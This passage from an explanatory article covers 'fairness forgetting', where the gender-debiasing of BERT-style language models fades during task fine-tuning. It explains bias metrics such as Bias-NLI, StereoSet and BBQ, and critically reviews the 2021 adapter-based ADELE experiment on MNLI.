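# Fairness forgetting: how debiasing of language models fades during task fine-tuning

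## Debiasing a language model before training it for a task

Fairness forgetting happens when a debiased language model's measured fairness advantage shrinks as the model trains further for a task. The advantage is the debiased model's fairness score minus the score of an undebiased model after the same task training. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021) coined the term in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* after most of their model's advantage disappeared between 10,000 and 25,000 training examples.

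Suppose a company downloads a model that its publisher describes as debiased, then trains it on 50,000 of its own labelled documents. The publisher's description applies to the model before that training, which changes its weights. An ordinary accuracy test may not show that the model's fairness has changed. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, compared two sizes of the language model ALBERT on working out whom a pronoun refers to. Both had an accuracy of 0.92, but the correlation between how readily the model linked "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation was 0.28 for one and 0.50 for the other.

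### From pretraining to a finished classifier

The procedure has two stages, debiasing and then task fine-tuning, with pretraining before them and evaluation after.

| Step | Data | What changes | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Billions of words of general text | Every parameter | A large company or well-funded laboratory |
| Debiasing | General text, rebalanced between social groups | Every parameter, or only a small added module | The model's publisher or a research group |
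| Task fine-tuning | Labelled examples of one task | Usually every parameter, plus a new output layer | The team that will use the model |
| Evaluation | Held-out task examples and bias tests | Nothing | The same team, if it tests for bias at all |

Most early experiments used BERT, a 2018 Google model that analyses text instead of writing it. Pretraining hides some of the words in a passage and adjusts BERT's parameters until it predicts them well. To fine-tune BERT for a task, a developer adds a new output layer (say, with an output for each of three possible answers) and continues training on labelled examples.

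The first two steps can be combined. Webster and colleagues pretrained one BERT model from scratch on rebalanced text, which took 36 hours on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, and released it with their other debiased models under the name Zari. Pretraining from scratch is seemingly impossible for most organisations, according to Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, so they usually give a published model a second, shorter round of pretraining. Debiasing tools are now easy to get. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) offers several debiasing methods in a Python package that works with the widely used Hugging Face model library.

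This kind of debiasing is task-agnostic because it happens before anyone has chosen the task. In task-specific debiasing, the developer instead alters the task's own training data or adds a fairness term to the quantity that training minimises. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, expect the task-specific approach to work best in most cases, but they note that each new task may need its own fairness measure, labels for sensitive attributes such as dialect, and demographic data about users. A small team often has none of these. Researchers still work on task-specific debiasing, including for older models. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, build the fairness step into fine-tuning and test it on BERT models because so many language-understanding systems use them.

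Task-agnostic debiasing is attractive because the debiased model can be reused. Webster and colleagues hoped it would be possible to "mitigate once" and carry the benefit into any number of later tasks. This works only if the debiasing survives fine-tuning, which the people who debiased the model neither see nor control.

### Where the associations come from

Language models learn stereotypes from their training text. The text contains "doctor" near "he" more often than near "she", and a model that predicts words well has to reflect such frequencies. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, an early study of smaller networks, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) tracked gender bias during training and found that training increased it while reducing prediction error.

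Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 checkpoints from several families of models. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, stereotyped preferences rose most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining. The researchers also counted how often the words in each test sentence occur together in samples of the pretraining text. These counts were unrelated to the model's preferences at the start of training but correlated with them by step 2,000. The correlation then stayed fairly stable, including through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that debiasing transferred between variants of the same model, and takes this as a sign that bias settles in during pretraining and persists through fine-tuning.

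Debiasing works against associations that the model learned early from a very large amount of text, and it usually uses far less text.

### Counterfactual data augmentation on one sentence

The most common debiasing method in this literature is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of training sentences with the group terms swapped. For example, if the training data contains "The doctor finished his shift," CDA adds "The doctor finished her shift."

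When the pronoun is hidden, the model predicts "his" with probability p and "her" with probability q. On the original sentence, the training loss is −log p, so training raises p, mostly by lowering the probabilities of competing words. On the copy, the loss is −log q, so training raises q and tends to lower p. The loss on the pair is −log p − log q, which for any fixed p + q is smallest when p equals q.

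The same thing happens across a corpus. If four sentences describe doctors finishing shifts, three with "his" and one with "her", a model that fits them perfectly gives "his" a probability of 75%. Adding the four swapped copies makes four of each, so the best fit becomes an even split. Similarly, if the hidden word is "doctor", a model that fits the balanced corpus gives it the same probability before "his shift" as before "her shift". The model should still learn the rest of what the sentences contain, such as that doctors work shifts.

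Lu and colleagues, who named the method, applied it to a task's own training data. In a system for resolving pronouns, it cut their measure of occupational bias by 66% without reducing accuracy. Later groups applied the method to general text, before training on a task. Lauscher and colleagues swapped 193 pairs of terms in a sample of Wikipedia and a corpus of books, producing about 105 million sentences for debiasing.

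A program that swaps gendered words has to account for grammar, because "her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others. It also has to avoid nonsensical swaps, such as turning Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth. Two-sided CDA trains on both the original and the swapped text, while one-sided CDA trains only on the swapped text. Webster and colleagues found that one-sided CDA changed their bias measures more but sometimes overcorrected, leaving a model that associated occupations with the opposite gender from before.

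The method also depends on its word list. In the same work, CDA on BERT Large cut gendered completions from 1.0 to 0.1 per sentence template when the test sentences used nouns like "poetess". When they used first names, which were not on the list, the figure fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. In a follow-up, swapping only names that begin with A to M also brought some improvement on names from N to Z. So CDA seems to generalize somewhat beyond its list, though I would not count on it doing so by much.

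### Full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA

Both debiasing and task training can change either the whole model or a small part of it.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model, of which BERT Base has about 110 million. The method is simple and usually gives good accuracy, but each task needs its own complete copy of the model.

An adapter is a small trainable module that a developer inserts into the model's layers while the original parameters stay frozen. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, with adapters that added only 3.6% more parameters per task. The version that Lauscher and colleagues use for debiasing computes

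Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r

at each layer. Here:

- r is the output of the layer's feed-forward part, a list of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in BERT Base.
- h is that same output after normalisation, which puts its numbers on a standard scale.
- D is the "down-projection", a matrix that compresses the 768 numbers in h to 48.
- g is a non-linear function, applied to each of those 48 numbers.
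- U is the "up-projection", a matrix that expands the result back to 768.

The adapter computes a correction and adds it to r. If U contained only zeros, the correction would be zero and r would not change. Each of the 12 layers has two 768 × 48 matrices, for a total of 884,736 parameters, which is under 1% of the model. Debiasing changes only these parameters, so whatever the model learns from the swapped sentences is stored in the adapter.

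LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also freezes the original weights, but it adds its correction to the weight matrices themselves. The model uses W + B · A in place of a frozen matrix W, and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. For a 768 × 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 adjusts 12,288. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning of GPT-3, with no slowdown when the finished model runs. This reduction explains why LoRA is used in recent debiasing work such as *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), which fine-tunes models on debiased text with it.

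Fairness forgetting depends on which parameters hold the debiasing and which ones the task training updates. These are separate decisions, often made by different people. A research group can put its debiasing in an adapter, and the next user can still fine-tune all the parameters, including the adapter's, as Lauscher and colleagues did in their standard task experiments. Freezing the debiased parameters preserves their values, but a new module trained on top can still change how the model behaves.

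### Two kinds of forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose earlier learning when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that this happens because the weights that mattered for task A change to meet the objectives of task B. Ordinary training on B does not penalise the network for getting worse at A.

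A pretrained model that is debiased and then trained for a task can forget something at each stage. Debiasing can make it forget some of its knowledge of language, and task training can then make it forget the debiasing. The literature uses much the same vocabulary for both losses, but "fairness forgetting" refers only to the second.

To debias RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, Fatemi and colleagues trained it further on 6.1 gigabytes of gender-balanced text, compared with the 160 gigabytes used in its original pretraining. After fine-tuning on each GLUE task, the debiased model's average score was 80.2, down from 86.5 without the debiasing. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the score fell from 64.1 to 38.9.

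Debiasing does not always cause such a severe drop. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) found that CDA lowered BERT's average GLUE score by only 0.22 points and raised GPT-2's by 1.20. They suspect that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what it needs for the task, even if debiasing had removed it. The results from Fatemi and colleagues partly fit this explanation, since their debiased model lost just half a point on MNLI, an inference task with nearly 400,000 training examples.

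A long run of task training that can restore lost grammar might also restore the stereotypes that debiasing removed, especially if the task data contain them. In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) treat damage to language ability and the relearning of bias as the two main problems of task-agnostic debiasing. They considered the first manageable with a good enough debiasing corpus, and the second still poorly understood.

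The two losses are distinct in principle but hard to measure separately. One common test, StereoSet, counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as the ideal. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would score 50% while knowing nothing about language. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with BERT. Further training on news text with the gendered words swapped brought the score to 50%, but so did further training on news text with no gendered words, which could only have worked by making the model forget. Some apparent debiasing may therefore be the first kind of forgetting. A fairness advantage of that sort could be fragile, since task training that repairs the model's language might also remove it.

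## How bias is scored before and after task training

Researchers score bias either in the language model itself (intrinsic bias) or in its behaviour on a task (extrinsic bias). They usually score debiasing intrinsically, because nobody has chosen a task yet. The model's eventual users need an extrinsic score, which could measure whether a hiring filter rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The distinction between implicit and explicit bias is separate, and *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) bases it on how openly a bias shows. Implicit and explicit bias can both appear in a model's answers.

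### Scores for the language model itself

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Words with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar. To test whether a model links men with science and women with art, a researcher computes this for each gendered word w:

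s(w) = average cos(w, science words) − average cos(w, art words)

WEAT effect size = (average s of male words − average s of female words) / standard deviation of s over all the gendered words

An effect size of zero means no difference, and a positive one means that the male words are closer to science.

StereoSet uses probabilities instead, with pairs such as "She is a nurse" (stereotyped) and "She is a doctor" (counter-stereotyped).

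StereoSet score = 100 × (items where the stereotyped version is more probable) / (all items)

A model that prefers the stereotype on 124 of 200 items scores 62. If debiasing lowers the score to 44, the model now prefers the stereotype on fewer than half the items, but its score is closer to the ideal of 50. It therefore makes sense to compare models by their distance from 50, which here falls from 12 to 6. The score is computed from sentence probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to a finished classifier that outputs only task labels.

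### Scores for a finished task model

Most extrinsic scores compare how a model treats two groups. Let Y be the correct answer and Ŷ the model's prediction, with 1 for the favourable outcome (a loan, for example). Three common standards are:

- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man). Both groups get the favourable prediction equally often.
- **Equality of opportunity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 1). Among people who should get it, both groups do so equally often.
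- **Equality of odds:** equality of opportunity, plus P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 0). The model also makes equally many wrong favourable predictions in both groups.

The bias score is the difference between the two groups' rates. The two fairness standards, demographic parity and equality of odds, can conflict. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly meets equality of odds but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

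Occupation prediction uses equality of opportunity. The usual dataset is Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues built in 2019 from online biographies. A classifier reads a biography and predicts the person's job, and for each job the gap is

Gap = (share of women in the job whom the model identifies) − (share of men in the job whom the model identifies)

If the model correctly classifies 60% of female surgeons and 75% of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −0.15. Researchers often combine the gaps for all jobs into one number by taking their root mean square, so that positive and negative gaps do not cancel.

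BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, is more common for recent chat models. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, use it to cover nine dimensions of fairness, including nationality and sexual orientation. An item in its style might read: "A grandmother and her grandson were setting up a laptop. Who was struggling?" The context is ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown". A disambiguated version adds a sentence that settles the question. The scores are

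s_DIS = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1]

with each one computed on its own kind of context. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 as the ideal. For example, if a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 60 "unknown", 30 stereotyped and 10 counter-stereotyped answers, the part in brackets is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. Its accuracy is 0.6, so s_AMB is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A model can thus lower its ambiguous score just by answering "unknown" more often, even if its remaining guesses are as stereotyped as before.

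### Bias-NLI on four predictions

The main evidence for fairness forgetting comes from Bias-NLI. Dev, Li and colleagues built it on natural language inference (NLI) in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019). In NLI, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

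For the premise "A woman bought a car" and the hypothesis "A physician bought a car", the correct label is neutral, because the woman may or may not be a physician. A model that associates physicians with men might answer "contradiction". Dev and colleagues generated over two million such pairs from 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and six gendered words. They put the occupation in the premise, while Lauscher and colleagues put the gendered word there, as in this example.

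Here are invented predictions for four pairs:

| Premise subject → hypothesis subject | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman → physician | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Contradiction |
| man → physician | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Entailment |
| woman → nurse | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Entailment |
| man → nurse | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Neutral |

Net Neutral (NN) is the average probability of "neutral", here (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.55) / 4 = 0.40. Fraction Neutral (FN) is the share of pairs where neutral is the most probable label, here 1/4 = 0.25. An ideal model would score 1 on both. Dev and colleagues also reported the share of pairs whose neutral probability exceeds a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7.

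FN can jump when a prediction switches from one label to another. If the second pair changed to 0.45 entailment and 0.50 neutral, FN would double to 0.50, while NN would rise only to 0.425. NN is therefore better for tracking gradual change, and Lauscher and colleagues plotted it against training size.

### The fairness advantage

If S(n) is a model's fairness score after training on n task examples, the fairness advantage is

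A(n) = S_debiased(n) − S_plain(n)

where "plain" refers to the undebiased model. This assumes that a higher score is fairer, as with NN. For scores where lower is fairer, the subtraction goes the other way round.

The plain model is needed because task training can change its score too. These invented NN scores show three possibilities:

| What happens | Plain, 10,000 | Debiased, 10,000 | A(10,000) | Plain, 100,000 | Debiased, 100,000 | A(100,000) |
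|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores fall | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Only the debiased score falls | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| The plain model catches up | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the debiased and plain models both lose 0.20, so debiasing helps as much as it did before. Without a plain model for comparison, the debiased model's loss would look like forgetting. In the bottom row, the debiased model's score never drops, but its advantage over the plain model shrinks. That counts as fairness forgetting by definition, though the name doesn't describe it well.

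A(n) is also noisier than the scores it comes from. If each average has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.04, so an advantage of 0.05 could easily be chance. The noise can be large for tests that differ from the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs designed to detect reliance on shared words, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Lauscher and colleagues had a similar problem with NN, which varied so much over five runs that they questioned its robustness.

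### Bias-NLI and the word-overlap shortcut

NN and FN never compare the male and female versions of a pair. Suppose a model gives all four pairs in the earlier example 0.60 for entailment and 0.40 for neutral, because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words. This model treats men and women identically, but its NN is 0.40, the same as before, and its FN is 0, which is worse.

Inference models do use such a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested models trained on MNLI with pairs like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which have the same words but do not imply each other. BERT answered "entailment" every time on pairs that swapped subject and object. The MNLI training set reinforces the shortcut, since by their count 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it. However, every hypothesis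 word in their overlap tests also appears in the premise, while a Bias-NLI hypothesis always has one new word, so the results apply to Bias-NLI only by analogy.

Dev and colleagues argued that they were not measuring ordinary model errors, because their models were right on almost 90% of normal test pairs but labelled only about 40% of Bias-NLI pairs neutral. I don't find this convincing, since a model relying on a shortcut would also be accurate on normal pairs and very inaccurate where the shortcut fails. They also argued that removing a random direction from the embeddings had little effect, whereas removing the direction from "he" to "she" made answers more neutral. This argument works well for the older GloVe embeddings. With BERT, removing the gender direction during both training and testing raised NN from 0.421 to 0.516, but removing a random direction lowered it to 0.338, which is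 not a small effect.

A better defence is that changing only the gendered word often changes the answer. In one example from Dev and colleagues, a model was given the premise "The driver owns a cabinet". It assigned "The man owns a cabinet" a 0.497 probability of entailment, but assigned "The woman owns a cabinet" only 0.040, with a 0.654 probability of contradiction. Word overlap is the same in both pairs, so it cannot explain the difference.

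Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained BERT Base on SNLI, another large inference dataset, and tested it on pairs that went from an occupation to a gendered word. The model answered "entailment" for 82% of stereotyped pairs (nurse → woman) but only 4% of counter-stereotyped ones (nurse → man), for which it most often answered "contradiction". All five English models they tested made mostly stereotyped errors on these pairs. Some Chinese models behaved differently, including one that answered "contradiction" on over 90% of pairs whether or not they fitted a stereotype. FN would make that model look extremely biased.

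They also trained models on data with a fixed number of wrong labels and varied the share of these that followed stereotypes from none to all. A good bias score should rise with that share. In English, a score based on FN had a correlation of −0.263 with it, while their own score, NLI-CoAL, reached 0.999:

NLI-CoAL = (E_stereotyped + C_counter-stereotyped + 1 − N_other) / 3

Here E, C and N are the shares of entailment, contradiction and neutral answers, and "other" means occupations without a strong stereotype. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that always answers "entailment" scores 0.67, which counts as more biased than BERT Base's 0.62. The simple difference E_stereotyped − E_counter-stereotyped would be 0 for that model and 0.78 for BERT Base.

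A score that compares genders can still depend on how the test sentences are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, subtracted FN for male words from FN for female words in a RoBERTa model. The difference was −0.114 with the original sentences and 0.175 with passive versions ("A car was bought by a physician"), so the apparent direction of the bias reversed. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that negating the verbs cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed how it ranked against another model.

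So Bias-NLI detects stereotypes, but its scores are poor estimates of how much bias a model has. A(n) avoids part of this problem because both models take the same test after the same task training, so a constant error that affects them equally cancels out, but the effect of a shortcut that grows stronger with training does not. Suppose that, without the shortcut, the debiased model answers "neutral" on 60% of pairs and the plain model on 30%. If both use the shortcut on 20% of pairs, their FN scores are 0.48 and 0.24, an advantage of 0.24. If more training raises shortcut use to 80%, the scores fall to 0.12 and 0.06, and the measured advantage shrinks to 0.06 even though the debiasing is intact.

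This is a serious possibility for the 2021 work, where ordinary BERT labelled only about 1% of pairs neutral after full MNLI training. Stereotypes alone probably can't explain such a low figure, since occupations like accountant have no strong gender stereotype. Reporting entailment and contradiction separately for stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pairs would help distinguish a returning stereotype from a growing shortcut.

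### Intrinsic and extrinsic scores often disagree

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a good intrinsic score predicts fair behaviour on a task. They made word embeddings both more and less biased, trained task models on them and compared WEAT, the intrinsic score, with the gaps between groups. The tasks were hate-speech detection in English and Spanish, and coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person) in English. No correlation held across all conditions. The clearest was moderate and positive, for coreference with one type of embedding, but several other conditions showed no correlation or a negative one.

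Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the task tests. Correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the coreference gap was about 0.1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure. Earlier work had found a strong correlation when both scores used the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recomputed the intrinsic score on another dataset, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes conflicting findings in this field to mismatched metrics and uses the same metric before and after prompting.

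The method of adapting a model may matter too. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, compared three intrinsic scores, including StereoSet, with three extrinsic ones, including BBQ, on eight small language models:

| How the model is adapted to the task | Range of the nine correlations |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.02 to 0.25 |
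| Adapters | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Prompting, with no weight changes | 0.29 to 0.44 |

This order makes sense because the more training changes a model, the less its earlier score should predict its later one. But with only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so none of these figures is precise.

Newer models show a similar gap between associations and decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, which can signal social class. When forced to guess a person's status, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but the surname made almost no difference when it scored otherwise identical candidates. Across the eight models, the correlation between associations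 and decisions was 0.201, an estimate again too imprecise to rule out a real relationship. The test concerned class instead of gender, and none of the models had further task training.

Reducing intrinsic bias can still make a model's task predictions fairer. In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained models to unlearn links between gender and wealth. This cut intrinsic gender bias by up to 94.9% and improved demographic parity on financial predictions by up to 82%, without reducing accuracy. The stereotype they targeted was closely related to the task, which may be why the benefit carried over to it.

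Intrinsic scores alone therefore cannot establish whether a model is fair on its task, even if they are taken after fine-tuning. If a study takes an extrinsic score only at the end of training and the debiased and plain models come out equal, the debiased model's advantage may have faded, or debiasing may never have helped on that task. Comparing a good StereoSet score before training with a bad task score afterwards doesn't settle this either, because the model might have done just as badly on the task after very little training. To show forgetting, researchers need to measure both models with the same extrinsic metric at two or more training sizes, and the debiased model must be clearly fairer at the smaller one.

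## The 2021 experiment with growing training sets

Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned a debiased and an undebiased BERT on the same task, using training sets of increasing size, and scored both models on Bias-NLI at each size. They were following up on a more hopeful result from Webster and colleagues, who had found on a very small task that debiasing survives fine-tuning.

That task was STS-B, in which a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. To measure gender bias, Webster and colleagues had models rate the similarity of "A nurse is walking" to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.56 for BERT Large and 0.06 for a version pretrained with CDA, although the second figure had a standard deviation of 0.21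 over five training runs. Correlations generally grew as the models learned the task, but they stayed lower for the debiased models than for ordinary BERT.

STS-B has 5,749 training examples, while MNLI has 392,702, about 68 times as many. Lauscher and colleagues wanted to know whether debiasing would also last through training on a dataset that large.

### The debiasing recipe

Their method, ADELE (adapter-based debiasing of language models), keeps BERT Base frozen and stores the debiasing in adapters inside it. The adapters have a bottleneck size of 48 and about 885,000 parameters in total.

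The researchers used a random third of English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, the two sources of BERT's own pretraining text. Most of the 193 pairs of terms to swap came from an existing list with entries like "bride" and "groom", and the researchers added three pairs, including "himself" and "herself". They trained the adapters on the resulting 105 million sentences for two epochs (complete passes), 16 examples at a time. This comes to about 13 million updates if each example was one sentence.

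The adapters were trained on the original sentences first and then on the swapped ones. This order may have caused overcorrection, which Webster and colleagues had seen when training on swapped text alone. The WEAT effect size went from 0.79, which was not statistically significant, to −0.98, a bias in the opposite direction. Lauscher and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that BERT had little WEAT bias to remove. In the follow-up *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation*, Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto (2022) placed each swapped sentence directly after its original.

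Results were better on other intrinsic tests. On BEC-Pro, which compares how strongly a model associates male and female words with occupations, average bias fell from 1.33 to 0.39. In sentences like "Olivia studied ___ at college", the overlap between the model's likely completions for male and female names rose from 81% to 89%. The researchers also added adapters to a multilingual BERT and trained them on English text, which lowered the German BEC-Pro score from 1.10 to 0.67.

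### Scores after full task training

For the extrinsic tests, the researchers fine-tuned every parameter for two, three or four epochs, whichever worked best on held-out task examples. These are the scores after training on the complete datasets:

| Score | BERT | ADELE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, gap between ratings for men and women (lower is fairer) | 0.313 | 0.121 | −0.192 |
| MNLI, Net Neutral (higher is fairer) | 0.082 | 0.173 | +0.091 |
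| MNLI, Fraction Neutral (higher is fairer) | 0.010 | 0.127 | +0.117 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.77% | 84.13% | −0.64 points |

After STS-B training, the debiased model did the task as well as BERT, and its gap was 61% smaller. This replicated Webster and colleagues' result with a different model and debiasing method.

The benefit after MNLI training was much smaller. ADELE's fairness advantage on NN is 0.173 − 0.082 = 0.091, a tenth of the distance between BERT's score and the ideal of 1. The improvement looks larger on FN because BERT labelled only 1% of pairs neutral and ADELE labelled 12 times as many. ADELE still gave the wrong label to 87% of the 1.9 million test pairs.

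Lauscher and colleagues also tested the Zari models from Webster and colleagues. The one pretrained with CDA had an NN of 0.163 after full MNLI training, close to ADELE's. But Zari is a BERT Large model, and the paper has no score for a BERT Large without debiasing, so Zari's fairness advantage cannot be calculated.

One would expect this contrast between the two tasks if longer training gradually undoes debiasing, but it is weak evidence because STS-B and MNLI differ in much more than size. They require different kinds of answers, and their bias scores have different scales.

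### Training on 10,000 to 200,000 examples

To compare results under the same conditions, Lauscher and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and ADELE on subsets of MNLI. The paper's text lists six sizes: 10,000, 25,000, 75,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 200,000 examples. The results chart includes a seventh, 50,000. They trained each model five times at each size, measured NN on Bias-NLI and accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, and took the average of each measure over the five runs. With seven sizes, that comes to 70 training runs.

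The paper is inconsistent about which parameters changed. The main text describes full fine-tuning of both models, but according to a footnote, the fairness forgetting experiment used frozen adapters. The footnote most likely refers to the remedy the researchers tried next, in which they froze the debiased model and trained a separate task adapter on top.

After training on 10,000 examples, ADELE kept much of its debiasing effect and was much fairer than BERT. By 25,000 examples, it had lost much of that effect, but it remained slightly and consistently fairer than BERT with larger training sets. Lauscher and colleagues left further investigation of this "fairness forgetting" to future work.

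The paper plots the scores for the individual sizes as curves, on a chart where NN shares an axis with accuracy, but gives no figures for them. The only advantage with an exact value is therefore the 0.091 from the complete dataset. Lauscher and colleagues present that result as evidence that ADELE works, since ADELE's 0.173 is about twice BERT's score. It is also what remains of a larger advantage, though a reader who saw only the final scores would have no reason to suspect this.

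The drop had appeared by 25,000 training examples, about 6% of MNLI. At the researchers' batch size of 32, two to four epochs on that many examples take roughly 1,600 to 3,100 updates, while the debiasing had taken millions. These updates are not equivalent, since the debiasing changed only the adapters and the task training changed the whole model. Still, a fairly short period of task training was enough to undo much of a very long period of debiasing.

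The smallest training set in the experiment had 10,000 examples, so the results don't establish that size as a safe limit. The advantage may already have been shrinking before that point. NN is only meaningful for a classifier that has learned the task, so there is no score at zero examples to compare with. The researchers also didn't test any size between 10,000 and 25,000, so the decline could have been gradual or sudden.

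### Noise between training runs

The 95% confidence intervals for NN were wide for both models, which surprised Lauscher and colleagues, given the size of the test set.

They suspected that NN itself caused the problem, but a large test set would not have prevented it. More test pairs make the score for one trained model more precise but don't reduce the differences between trained models. For example, the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained would still have scored very differently on the word-overlap pairs if the test had contained a million more.

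What matters here is the number of runs. With five, the 95% confidence interval for an average extends

2.776 × s / √5 ≈ 1.24 × s

on either side, where s is the standard deviation between runs and 2.776 is the multiplier for such a small sample. Suppose s were 0.05 for both models. Each average would then have an interval of about ±0.06, and the difference between them one of about ±0.07. An advantage of 0.09 would be statistically significant, but one of 0.05 would not. To narrow the interval for the difference to ±0.03, the researchers would need about 23 runs of each model at each size.

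The large advantage at 10,000 examples should therefore be more reliable than the small one that persists with larger training sets. The consistency of the small advantage is still evidence for it. If ADELE was ahead at all seven sizes, and the sizes count as independent tests, the probability of this happening between two equally fair models is 1 in 128.

But the runs were not fully independent. Every ADELE run started from the same BERT checkpoint and, it appears, the same trained adapters. The intervals therefore cover randomness in task training but not in pretraining or debiasing, and a second set of adapters made the same way might hold up better or worse. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) gives an idea of how much the pretraining seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, can matter. Two MNLI models built on the same BERT agreed on 88.3% of difficult pairs where "entailment"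 was the wrong answer, while two built on BERTs with different pretraining seeds agreed on 81.9%.

The experiment also covers only one model, one debiasing method, one task and one kind of bias, and it treats gender as binary, a restriction that Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge. Larger training sets also mean more updates per epoch, from 313 with 10,000 examples to 6,250 with 200,000, so the effect of seeing more sentences cannot be separated from the effect of changing the weights more times. Part of the measured loss of fairness could come from the model relying more on word overlap as a shortcut, rather than from stereotypes returning.

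### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly by comparing a debiased model with a plain one on the same extrinsic score at several training set sizes above 10,000. Several later studies are similar in some respects.

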